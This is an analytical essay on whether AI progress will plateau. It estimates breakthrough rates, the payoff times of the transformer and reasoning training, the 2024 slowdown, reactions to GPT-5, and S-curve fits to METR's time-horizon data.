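With so few cases, the estimated rate depends more on what is counted than on any refinement of the model. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and large language models. That is one every 4.7 years, twice the rate that 80,000 Hours gives for fundamental advances.

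The calculation is too generous, because the 14 years begin with a breakthrough. Anyone who starts the clock at an arrival and then includes it in the count will overestimate the rate. After AlexNet there were two more breakthroughs in 14 years, or one every seven. Starting instead at Dartmouth gives three in 70 years:

| What the forecaster counts | Average gap in years | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|
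| New drivers, according to 80,000 Hours | 1–2 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Three breakthroughs in 14 years | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Two breakthroughs in the 14 years after AlexNet | 7 | 4.9 |
| Fundamental advances, according to 80,000 Hours | 10 | 6.9 |
| Three breakthroughs since 1956 | 23 | 16 |

The list is open to dispute. Large language models are transformers trained on a lot of text, so a stricter judge would count the two as one breakthrough. Reasoning training, which did more than anything else to prevent a visible plateau in 2024, isn't on the list. The count since 1956 also leaves out backpropagation, which most researchers would consider at least as important as AlexNet. 80,000 Hours similarly lists reasoning training and longer thinking time as separate new drivers, although OpenAI introduced both with the same model.

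Even a perfect list would be short. A standard way to allow for this is to treat the true rate as unknown, start without a preference for any particular timescale, and update on the record. If *k* breakthroughs have arrived in *T* years, the probability of still waiting after another *t* years is

$$P(t) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k}$$

With two breakthroughs in 14 years, the median forecast wait for the next is 5.8 years and the 90th percentile is 30 years. Treating the rate as known, at an average of one every seven years, would give 4.9 and 16 years. Having only two cases to estimate the rate from therefore adds about a year to the median but nearly doubles the 90th percentile, so the median alone leaves out most of the forecast's uncertainty.

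### Whether success makes the next breakthrough harder

All these calculations either leave out the research community or include only its size. Lu and colleagues argue that the variety of its work also matters. In an October 2026 study of 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025, they conclude that each breakthrough attracts so many researchers that fewer develop the ideas that might lead to the next one.

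Lu and colleagues measured how concentrated research is by picking out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 for decades, through the aftermath of the second AI winter and the first years of deep learning, then rose to 0.33 within eight years of the transformer's appearance in 2017. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period. Researchers have moved from one subfield to another about 919,000 times since 1990, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI. Established mid-career researchers were the most likely to move into AI.

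The study then tracks individual ideas, treating each noun as one. An idea counts as new when it first appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as out of use after three years below that level. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and after the transformer, and fell again each time. After each breakthrough, the number of ideas in use levelled off higher than before and then declined, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. The curve has begun to bend downwards after large language models too, but Lu and colleagues say that three years of data are too few for a firm conclusion. They find a similar cycle in structural biology after the arrival of a new kind of electron microscopy and the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

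In the commenter's equation, *N* should then count separate lines of research instead of people. Ten thousand newcomers all working on variations of the same method may shorten the wait for a new driver that builds on it, but do little to make a replacement for it arrive sooner.

This is a plausible reason to expect fundamental advances to become rarer, but the study doesn't measure how often they arrive. New nouns are a rough measure of new ideas, and most have nothing to do with breakthroughs. The study's three breakthroughs (AlexNet, the transformer and the surge of work on language models that it dates from 2022) came five years apart, so the gaps between them have not grown. AI also kept producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science, and its lead widened with each cycle. The study covers only published papers, while much of the work on frontier models happens inside companies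 that keep their methods secret.

The evidence that concentration does harm is weakest for new drivers. Reasoning training arrived in 2024, when research was more concentrated than at any earlier point in the data, and it built directly on the dominant approach. Concentration should matter more if a plateau exposed a limit of that approach, because the replacement might then come from a neglected field, as deep learning once did. But a long plateau would also give researchers a reason to leave the crowded field. Lu and colleagues have no example of this in their data, because there has been no long AI slump since their measure of concentration began to rise.

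## How long a new technique takes to pay off

After researchers discover a new technique, developers still have to make it work at scale, collect suitable data, obtain chips and find someone to pay for them. In the formula for a plateau's length, *p* is the time from the discovery until progress returns to its old pace. The transformer and reasoning training each took about three years to go from the first paper to a model that other companies rushed to copy.

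### From the transformer to GPT-3

A team of mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer in a June 2017 paper on machine translation. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer uses attention, a calculation that lets each token draw directly on the others, so a chip can process a whole passage at once. The largest version set translation records after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. The transformer therefore led in translation from the start, and the later delay came from turning it into a general language model.

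OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with over ten times as many parameters and new training text that OpenAI gathered from links Reddit users had recommended. Training it cost only about $43,000, according to figures quoted by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At that price, money and hardware can't explain the delay. More likely, OpenAI needed the time to prepare better data and to find out that a model trained only to predict text would pick up other skills.

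GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, did need money and hardware. It took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, which would have cost roughly $3 million at GPT-2's prices. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and supplied the chips. The model was too large for any single chip, so engineers had to split it across many. The scaling-law paper of January 2020 also gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a much larger run would be worth the cost.

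The 2020 scaling laws led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and DeepMind corrected this only in 2022, with Chinchilla. Byrnes suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

### From worked steps to o1

In January 2022, Google researchers showed that very large models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Two months later, researchers from Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model attempts problems, keeps the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and trains on it. This is close to the basic idea of RLVR. OpenAI released the first version of o1 two and a half years later, on 12 September 2024.

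OpenAI has never fully explained what took so long, but a shortage of chips was probably not the main cause, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems with checkable answers, a model that can already solve some of them, and software that can run and score huge numbers of long attempts. Companies also had less reason to take a risk on it while larger pretraining runs were still producing better models.

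Competitors caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, and Google previewed one in December. DeepSeek published R1, with its parameters and a description of its training, on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released a reasoning model in February. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a pretrained model only a month old, and later said the reasoning stage cost about $294,000.

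| Technique | Milestone | Date | Months since the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT | June 2018 | 12 |
| Transformer | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 20 |
| Transformer | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 35 |
| Transformer | ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 |
| Reasoning training | STaR | March 2022 | 2 |
| Reasoning training | o1 | September 2024 | 32 |
| Reasoning training | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 36 |

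The first paper on a technique is easy to identify only in hindsight. In 2022, STaR was one of many proposals. Counting from STaR, reasoning training took almost three years to pay off, but a forecaster who dates its discovery to o1 will get a figure of a few months.

A forecaster should also add *p* to the search time only if nothing suitable is already in development when progress slows. If new drivers arrive every one or two years and each takes 32 months to develop, there is a 74 to 93 percent chance that at least one is in development at any given time. If fundamental advances arrive once every ten years and take 35 months to develop, the chance is only about 25 percent. Waiting for a fundamental advance therefore usually means waiting for the discovery and then for nearly all of its development.

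### How large a step the transformer was

How long a technique takes to restore the old pace also depends on how much it contributes. Josephson (2025), in the Epoch AI guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives a common estimate that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient. The post discusses research by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reports a combined 3.5-fold gain from three smaller refinements, measured on a small version of GPT-2. It takes the transformer's much larger gain from earlier research instead of measuring it.

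In a 2025 forum post, a forecaster converted the estimate into time. The post assumes a threefold gain in efficiency per year and attributes about a third of AI progress to algorithms. It gives only these inputs and the result, but the following calculation comes close:

$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 3} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

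That is 8 to 14 months of progress, and the forecaster gives 9 to 15. The forecaster doubted the result, guessing that AI would be more than a year behind if nobody had invented the transformer. But the forecaster added that the calculation might be measuring something different.

Other papers have measured the gain differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and estimated a 7.2-fold gain (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers and extended the trends to larger scales. Its current version gives a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017, a little below the 91-fold that Forethought reported, and a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation,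 since the largest model trained had 29 million parameters.

The next table converts each estimate into time at two rates: the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord's figures imply, and the threefold yearly gain from algorithms alone.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency | Months of total progress | Months of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2-fold | 10 | 22 |
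| Josephson, low end | 10-fold | 11 | 25 |
| Josephson, high end | 50-fold | 19 | 43 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 scale | 77-fold | 21 | 47 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 352-fold | 28 | 64 |

The largest gain is almost 50 times the smallest, but when expressed in months of total progress, the estimates differ by less than a factor of three. By these estimates, the gain from the transformer equaled between 1 and 2.5 years of progress at the usual rate.

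A technique that gave the same gain would be worth more months of progress during a plateau in compute. If effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, a 10- to 50-fold gain would equal 18 to 31 months of progress. AI would jump ahead but then continue at the slower rate, unless the technique also made each further increase in compute more valuable. The transformer did this to some extent. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, its advantage over the LSTM grew about 29 percent a year from 2017 to 2023 as training runs got larger.

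Efficiency figures may also understate the transformer's benefit because they measure calculations rather than time. An LSTM must work through a passage in order, so it can't make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could be too low if the transformer made large amounts of compute easier to use.

Reasoning training is even harder to describe with one multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or 11 months of progress at twelvefold a year. A LessWrong commenter on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that reasoning training made possible advanced mathematics and tool use that were far out of reach for GPT-4. Test scores also suggest that it was worth more than 11 months. On Anthropic's version of the capability index,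 o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. If that scale is comparable with Epoch AI's, on which models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, the gap equals about two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

### AlphaFold

Much larger jumps are possible in a single field. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Researchers compare such programs every two years on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best program scored about 40 out of 100 in 2016, the first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. The forecaster who converted the transformer's gain into months estimated that AlphaFold's gain equaled at least five years of progress, and possibly decades.

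The improvement was so fast partly because laboratories had already spent half a century determining the roughly 170,000 protein structures that DeepMind used for training, the test had a clear score, and the program needed little compute compared with language models. DeepMind also borrowed attention from the transformer, an idea from 2017 that had its largest effect in biology three years later. A university team published a program of nearly the same quality in mid-2021. AlphaFold shows that a technique can produce results almost at once if the data and hardware already exist, but it doesn't show that the same would happen across all the tasks people want AI to do.

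### Whether a successor would rise gradually or suddenly

Forecasters disagree about what would happen if large language models reached a limit and something else replaced them. One contributor to a LessWrong debate, assuming that AGI arrives around 2033 through a major innovation, expected a new design to appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The contributor argued that prediction error had fallen smoothly through the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and that the trend had steepened less than twofold. Most progress also comes from many small improvements. In one public contest, 21 separate changes cut the training time of a small language model by a factor of 15.

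Byrnes expects a much more abrupt payoff. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a learning algorithm more like the brain's will. He takes the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, and thinks it must be fairly simple because its design fits into the human genome. Language models became useful quickly by imitating text, but in his view imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. He expects an algorithm that learns without imitation to look unimpressive for a long time, because it would have to work out everything for itself. By the time it could do valuable work, it would be close to surpassing people. Byrnes compares this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and needed little extra training to go from the level of a skilled player to far above it. He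 expects the last stage to take between zero and two years and at most about 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes's case depends on the new algorithm needing very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing each as one byte would take 100 terabytes, the memory of some 3,000 such cards. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years, though he names a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases. He expected language models to remain mere research tools, but they have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

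Byrnes later looked for support in the history of language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, improvements to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He reasons that if a new design gets close to its best possible efficiency within a few years, a powerful successor wouldn't need long refinement. His best example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, about a 600th of the original cost. He attributes only about a fivefold saving to better learning methods and the rest to cheaper hardware, better data and more efficient code. A critic replied that Byrnes relied on a study of six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, one of which doubled efficiency. Byrnes himself considers the history weak evidence.

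The past cases fit neither account well. Ho and colleagues found only slightly faster algorithmic progress after most of the dates they tested, with a clear difference only between the years before and after the start of 2017. That favours the gradual view, although they warn that smaller changes might not show up in their data. But the transformer didn't start behind the LSTM in translation. Reasoning training produced a sudden jump when OpenAI released o1, even though researchers had worked on its components for years. AlphaFold 2 was a more abrupt advance, but the first AlphaFold had already led the field two years earlier. None of these techniques came from outside deep learning or needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, so these cases don't rule out his scenario.

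Part of the dispute is about the difference between continuity in design and continuity in performance. An opponent of the gradual view pointed out that inventors didn't develop cars by improving horses. The same person suggested that companies usually start selling a new technology once it is slightly better than the old one, so performance can rise smoothly even when the design is completely new.

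The two sides differ less about the length of a plateau than their language suggests. Both allow about two years between the first signs of success and the new technique taking over, but they disagree about what follows. A technique that makes progress 1.5 to 2 times faster would only partly reverse a 3.4-fold slowdown, so the gradual view implies that ending a severe plateau might take several such techniques. Byrnes's algorithm would end it completely, but he thinks it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

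### Hardware that is already waiting

The next technique should need less time to scale up than the transformer did, because companies have already built the hardware. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a company could give a technique invented in 2030 enough compute almost immediately. He expects that if scaling stopped working, there would be "a few months of confusion" while companies tried ideas they already had.

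The largest model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, nearly 14,000 times as much. One of the 100,000-chip systems of 2024, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could complete GPT-3's training in about two hours, so a developer could take a new technique through that entire range without building new hardware.

A plateau in returns would leave even more compute available. If compute kept growing by 50 percent a year, it would grow another 3.4-fold over three years without useful progress. Companies could also move chips away from the old method once it stopped improving results. A plateau in compute would leave less to spare, but the existing chips would still be available for a technique that used them better.

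Hardware that is already available might also shorten the search, since the benefits of some algorithms appear only in large experiments. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method for saving memory that seemed to matter little until models became large. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* thought the benefits of multi-query attention at scale were easy to predict, and noted that the transformer is a huge improvement even in very small models. Small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support the commenter, because they show that the transformer outperforms the LSTM but don't show the full size of its advantage.

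Alexander's estimate of a few months is still optimistic. The chips and strong pretrained models for reasoning training were available from 2022, but the technique took two more years because developers had to solve problems that more chips couldn't solve. Companies would probably work faster if their main method had stopped improving, and competitors copied o1 quickly, which shows how short the last step can be. But those competitors knew that the method worked, and nobody would know that about an untested idea during a plateau. A very different algorithm might also run badly on chips designed around transformers. And if investors gave up during a long plateau, companies might not replace their chips as they wore out.

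Existing hardware could also make the recovery uneven. A technique that starts with 1 percent of a company's compute can grow a hundredfold before the company needs new chips, as reinforcement learning did after 2024. Progress might exceed the old pace for a year or two, then slow again once the technique uses all the available compute.

Having hardware already available shortens a short plateau proportionally more than a long one. Suppose it cuts the time a new technique takes to pay off from three years to one, and nothing suitable is in development when the search begins. If new drivers of progress arrive every two years on average, the median time until one takes effect falls from 4.4 years to 2.4. For a fundamental advance, the median falls only from 9.9 years to 7.9, because most of that time goes into finding the idea.

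## The supposed stall of 2024 and other predictions of a plateau

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were no longer producing much better AI models. On some measures, progress had been slow for more than a year. But OpenAI had released the first reasoning model two months earlier, and the time horizon was soon growing faster than before. The episode is the best-documented recent example of a gap between one driver of progress and the next, although its length depends heavily on how it is measured.

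### What people saw in 2023 and 2024

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it should have quadrupled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. METR's original estimates show it rising from about 5 minutes to 9. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates, using more tasks and different software, which lowered both figures:

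| Model | Released | Original estimate in minutes | Revised estimate in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, updated version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 5–6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

Both sets of estimates show slow progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, with a gain of between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold. Progress nearly stopped after November 2023 in the original figures, but before then in the revised ones. The confidence intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also overlap, so the exact shape of the slowdown is unknown.

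Measuring AI in minutes of human work adds to the uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. In that range, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the time horizon. The minutes therefore overstate both the already small improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and the jump to 40 minutes with o1. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the resulting curve almost matched METR's, so the slow stretch is probably not just a result of the unit.

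The press reports concerned Orion, which OpenAI was training to succeed GPT-4. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous OpenAI employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* (2024) also reported that Google was making changes after similar difficulties. The technology news site The Decoder added that Google's Gemini 2.0 was reportedly missing internal targets and that Anthropic was rumoured to have stopped work on its largest model, Opus 3.5.

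Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had left to start a rival company, told Reuters the same month that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The remark carried weight because he had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling, but his new company had much less money than its competitors and stood to benefit if money mattered less. He did not predict a general halt, saying, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Sparks (2024) went further in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, suggesting that the era of exponential AI growth might be ending.

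The reports about Orion were less damaging to the scaling law than they sounded. If the model matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, the remaining three-quarters only multiplied its compute by four. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute, so the expected further gain was

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 70} \approx 0.33$$

or about a third of the earlier jump. The comparison is rough, because models don't improve evenly over a training run, but a gain far smaller than the last one is what the scaling law would predict.

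OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally meant to call it GPT-5, but that the model never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of a GPT-5. By Kaplan's figures, it still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Epoch AI puts the pace before 2024 at about 8 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, a 10-point gain would have taken 15 months at that pace, and OpenAI made it in nine. But o1, which came out two months before GPT-4.5, scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5, so customers could already buy something better.

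### How long the gap lasted

Lee gives o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024, a time horizon of 40 minutes, about seven times GPT-4o's. In METR's revised data, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this speedup comes from the new tasks, since the original estimates for the two recent periods were 165 and 109 days. With either set of tasks, progress after the slow stretch was well above the old average.

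There are several reasonable ways to date the gap, all starting with GPT-4's release in March 2023:

| The gap ends when | Date | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| Another model overtakes GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index | February 2024 | 11 |
| OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | September 2024 | 18 |
| OpenAI releases a larger pretrained model, GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 |
| Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 32 |

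The 11-month figure comes from The Decoder, which reports that Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead and that the lead then changed 17 more times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. This figure measures how long competitors took to catch up, which is not quite how long progress was slow. The last two figures cover only pretraining. The most useful estimate of how long AI as a whole took to start improving quickly again is 18 months.

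Even 18 months may be too long, because it is counted from GPT-4, which was ahead of the trend. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds in March 2022. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 did. By May 2024 they would have reached 6.5 minutes, close to GPT-4o's actual 5 or 6, so the trend had caught up by then. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown in 2024. Its growth sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o and five months before the preview of o1, so reasoning training can't have started that acceleration. However, Epoch AI warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the earlier pace hard to estimate.

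The gap was short partly because the search for a replacement was over before the gap began. Researchers published STaR, an early method of reasoning training, a year before GPT-4's release, and turning the idea into o1 took 30 months. In the formula *D* = *s* + *p* − *l*, with time counted in years from March 2023 and no lag, that gives

$$D = -1 + 2.5 - 0 = 1.5 \text{ years}$$

If researchers had found the idea only when newspapers began to report a slowdown, and had then needed the same 30 months, reasoning models would have arrived in May 2027. But when the reports appeared, OpenAI had already been selling access for two months to a preview of o1, which used the technique that ended the gap. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had trained Orion, the model that drew attention to the gap, partly on text written by o1.

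A single 18-month gap is weak evidence about how long the next one would last. The earlier formula for an unknown arrival rate, applied to one wait of 1.5 years, gives a median forecast of another 1.5 years but a 90th percentile of 13.5 years. The next gap may also begin in very different circumstances. In 2024, compute was still growing quickly and reinforcement learning was still cheap to expand. A plateau caused by slower compute growth around 2029 would begin without either advantage. The 2024 episode is better evidence about what happens when one technique starts to fall short of expectations while compute keeps growing.

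### Whether pretraining stalled or waited for hardware

Some contributors to LessWrong deny that pretraining ever stalled. In their account, companies had no hardware for a much larger run than GPT-4's until new data centres opened, and meanwhile worked mainly on making models cheaper. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, were the first models to become more capable through substantially more pretraining, with perhaps 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. If so, the slow progress of 2023 and 2024 reflected a short plateau in compute, which new data centres would have ended even if no one had discovered reasoning training.

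Later evidence supports only part of this account. If a lack of hardware had been holding back larger pretraining runs, Gemini 3 Pro should have stood out from the models before it. It scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, seven months after o3 scored 147. That is about 12 points a year, slightly below the average of 14 since reasoning models appeared. Opus 4.5 is also a doubtful example, because Nesov guesses that it took less than five times GPT-4's compute.

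Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, is a better example, since its above-trend scores probably came from a much larger pretraining run. Mowshowitz accepts that someone judging by public models alone could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mythos also had effects outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, which can find such flaws on its own.

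GPT-4.5 also supports the hardware explanation, since it was a larger pretrained model and improved respectably on GPT-4o. The main problem for the explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining seems to have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, if Mowshowitz reads the company's graph correctly, even though OpenAI's computing power grew greatly in those years. OpenAI apparently chose to use the added compute for reasoning and for serving customers, which it would hardly have done if larger pretraining runs had looked like the best use of it.

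So pretraining probably still worked in 2024 but produced smaller gains for the same compute than the alternatives. That helps explain why the gap was short, because a company that could choose between two ways of using compute switched to the better one. It also means nobody has seen what happens when both stop producing worthwhile gains at the same time.

### The reaction to GPT-5

Predictions of a plateau returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. According to 80,000 Hours, a story spread among journalists and academics that GPT-5 was a massive failure and AI progress had more or less stopped. Specialists made less extreme claims but also became more cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over a year.

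The specialists had good reasons. Reasoning training had made models much better at mathematics and programming, and many people in the industry had hoped the improvement would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. By the second half of 2025 it mostly hadn't. 80,000 Hours also estimates that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking time. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every user ten or a hundred minutes. The gains of 2024 and early 2025 therefore looked like a one-time boost. As late as early 2026, a contributor to LessWrong expected the time horizon to return to doubling every seven months by the end of the year, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

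Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave the most careful version of this view. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to about 15 percent. Greenblatt saw weaker returns from pretraining and no very large jumps from reinforcement learning. But he didn't think progress had reached the top of an S-curve, and he expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, somewhat faster than its historical average.

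One of Greenblatt's observations depended on estimates that METR later revised. He suspected that o3 had brought a single jump, after which progress had returned to roughly its old speed. In METR's original estimates, the horizon rose from 94 minutes with o3 to 138 minutes with GPT-5 in 113 days, a doubling time of 204 days. In the revised estimates, which use a better set of tasks, it rose from 121 minutes to 214, a doubling time of 137 days. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish either doubling time, but the apparent slowdown after o3 disappears in the revised estimates.

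Progress then outpaced even Greenblatt's moderate forecast. At one doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's revised time horizon, AI would have reached just under 10 hours in April 2026. METR found that Mythos had already reached about 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress at Anthropic has also roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

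Mathematics gives a clear comparison because a very hard test appeared just before GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

80,000 Hours concluded in early 2026, before most of these results, that companies scale up one method until its returns fall and then find another, so individual methods can disappoint while overall progress stays steady. The pattern held again after GPT-5, but it could end, and 80,000 Hours left open whether companies might at some point run out of new methods for a couple of years. Two years without a plateau are weak evidence on that question. If plateaus began at random once every five years on average,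 there would still be a 67 percent chance of seeing none between November 2024 and November 2026.

### Fitting an S-curve to progress

A statistical version of the plateau argument appeared in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

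Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The curve first looks exponential, then passes an inflection point where growth in minutes per year is fastest, and then levels off. Ge and colleagues estimated that AI had passed the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a second model, which explains why a plateau might follow years of exponential growth. It treats a system's ability as its base ability multiplied by a bonus for reasoning, with a separate S-curve for each:

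$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

In this model, base ability *b* passed its inflection point in November 2024, just as newspapers were reporting a stall, and reasoning *r* was forecast to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together can resemble exponential growth until the last one passes its inflection point. On this view, METR's trend continued because researchers kept finding new techniques, and would end if they stopped.

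That is the strongest part of the paper, and it fits what happened in 2024. The estimated dates are much weaker. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, the estimated inflection point falls between o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. That would put the ceiling between three and four hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, almost five hours, in December 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, METR's corrected estimate is 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, five hours, is above that ceiling.

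The S-curve seemed to fit well mainly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they had fitted the S-curve by minimising that same error, measured in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the few newest models, because a 20 percent error is about a minute for GPT-4 and almost half an hour for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They present the paper as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a rigorous forecast.

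METR rejects S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in the data can then produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a plateau, but it also means a long exponential trend can't rule out a plateau.

The two-part model did better than the single curve, since it didn't expect a slowdown before the middle of 2026. Its later predictions can't be tested against METR's graph, because the graph ends with Mythos in May and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But until July the model followed METR's old trend, which was already too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original 138 minutes gives about five hours for April 2026, less than a third of what Mythos achieved. More recent evidence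 doesn't suggest a plateau either. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Critics of scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that scaling alone won't lead to AGI. People often quote the essay as a failed prediction that AI progress would stop. Marcus replies that it was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger networks and more data without any change in approach.

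In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus raises several objections to METR's result for Mythos. A success rate of 50 percent is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability. The tasks are all about software, so they don't show that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. And many recent gains may come from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's answers. Marcus counts these as symbolic methods, the kind of hand-designed logic he has long wanted to see combined with neural networks, and sees their success as a vindication.

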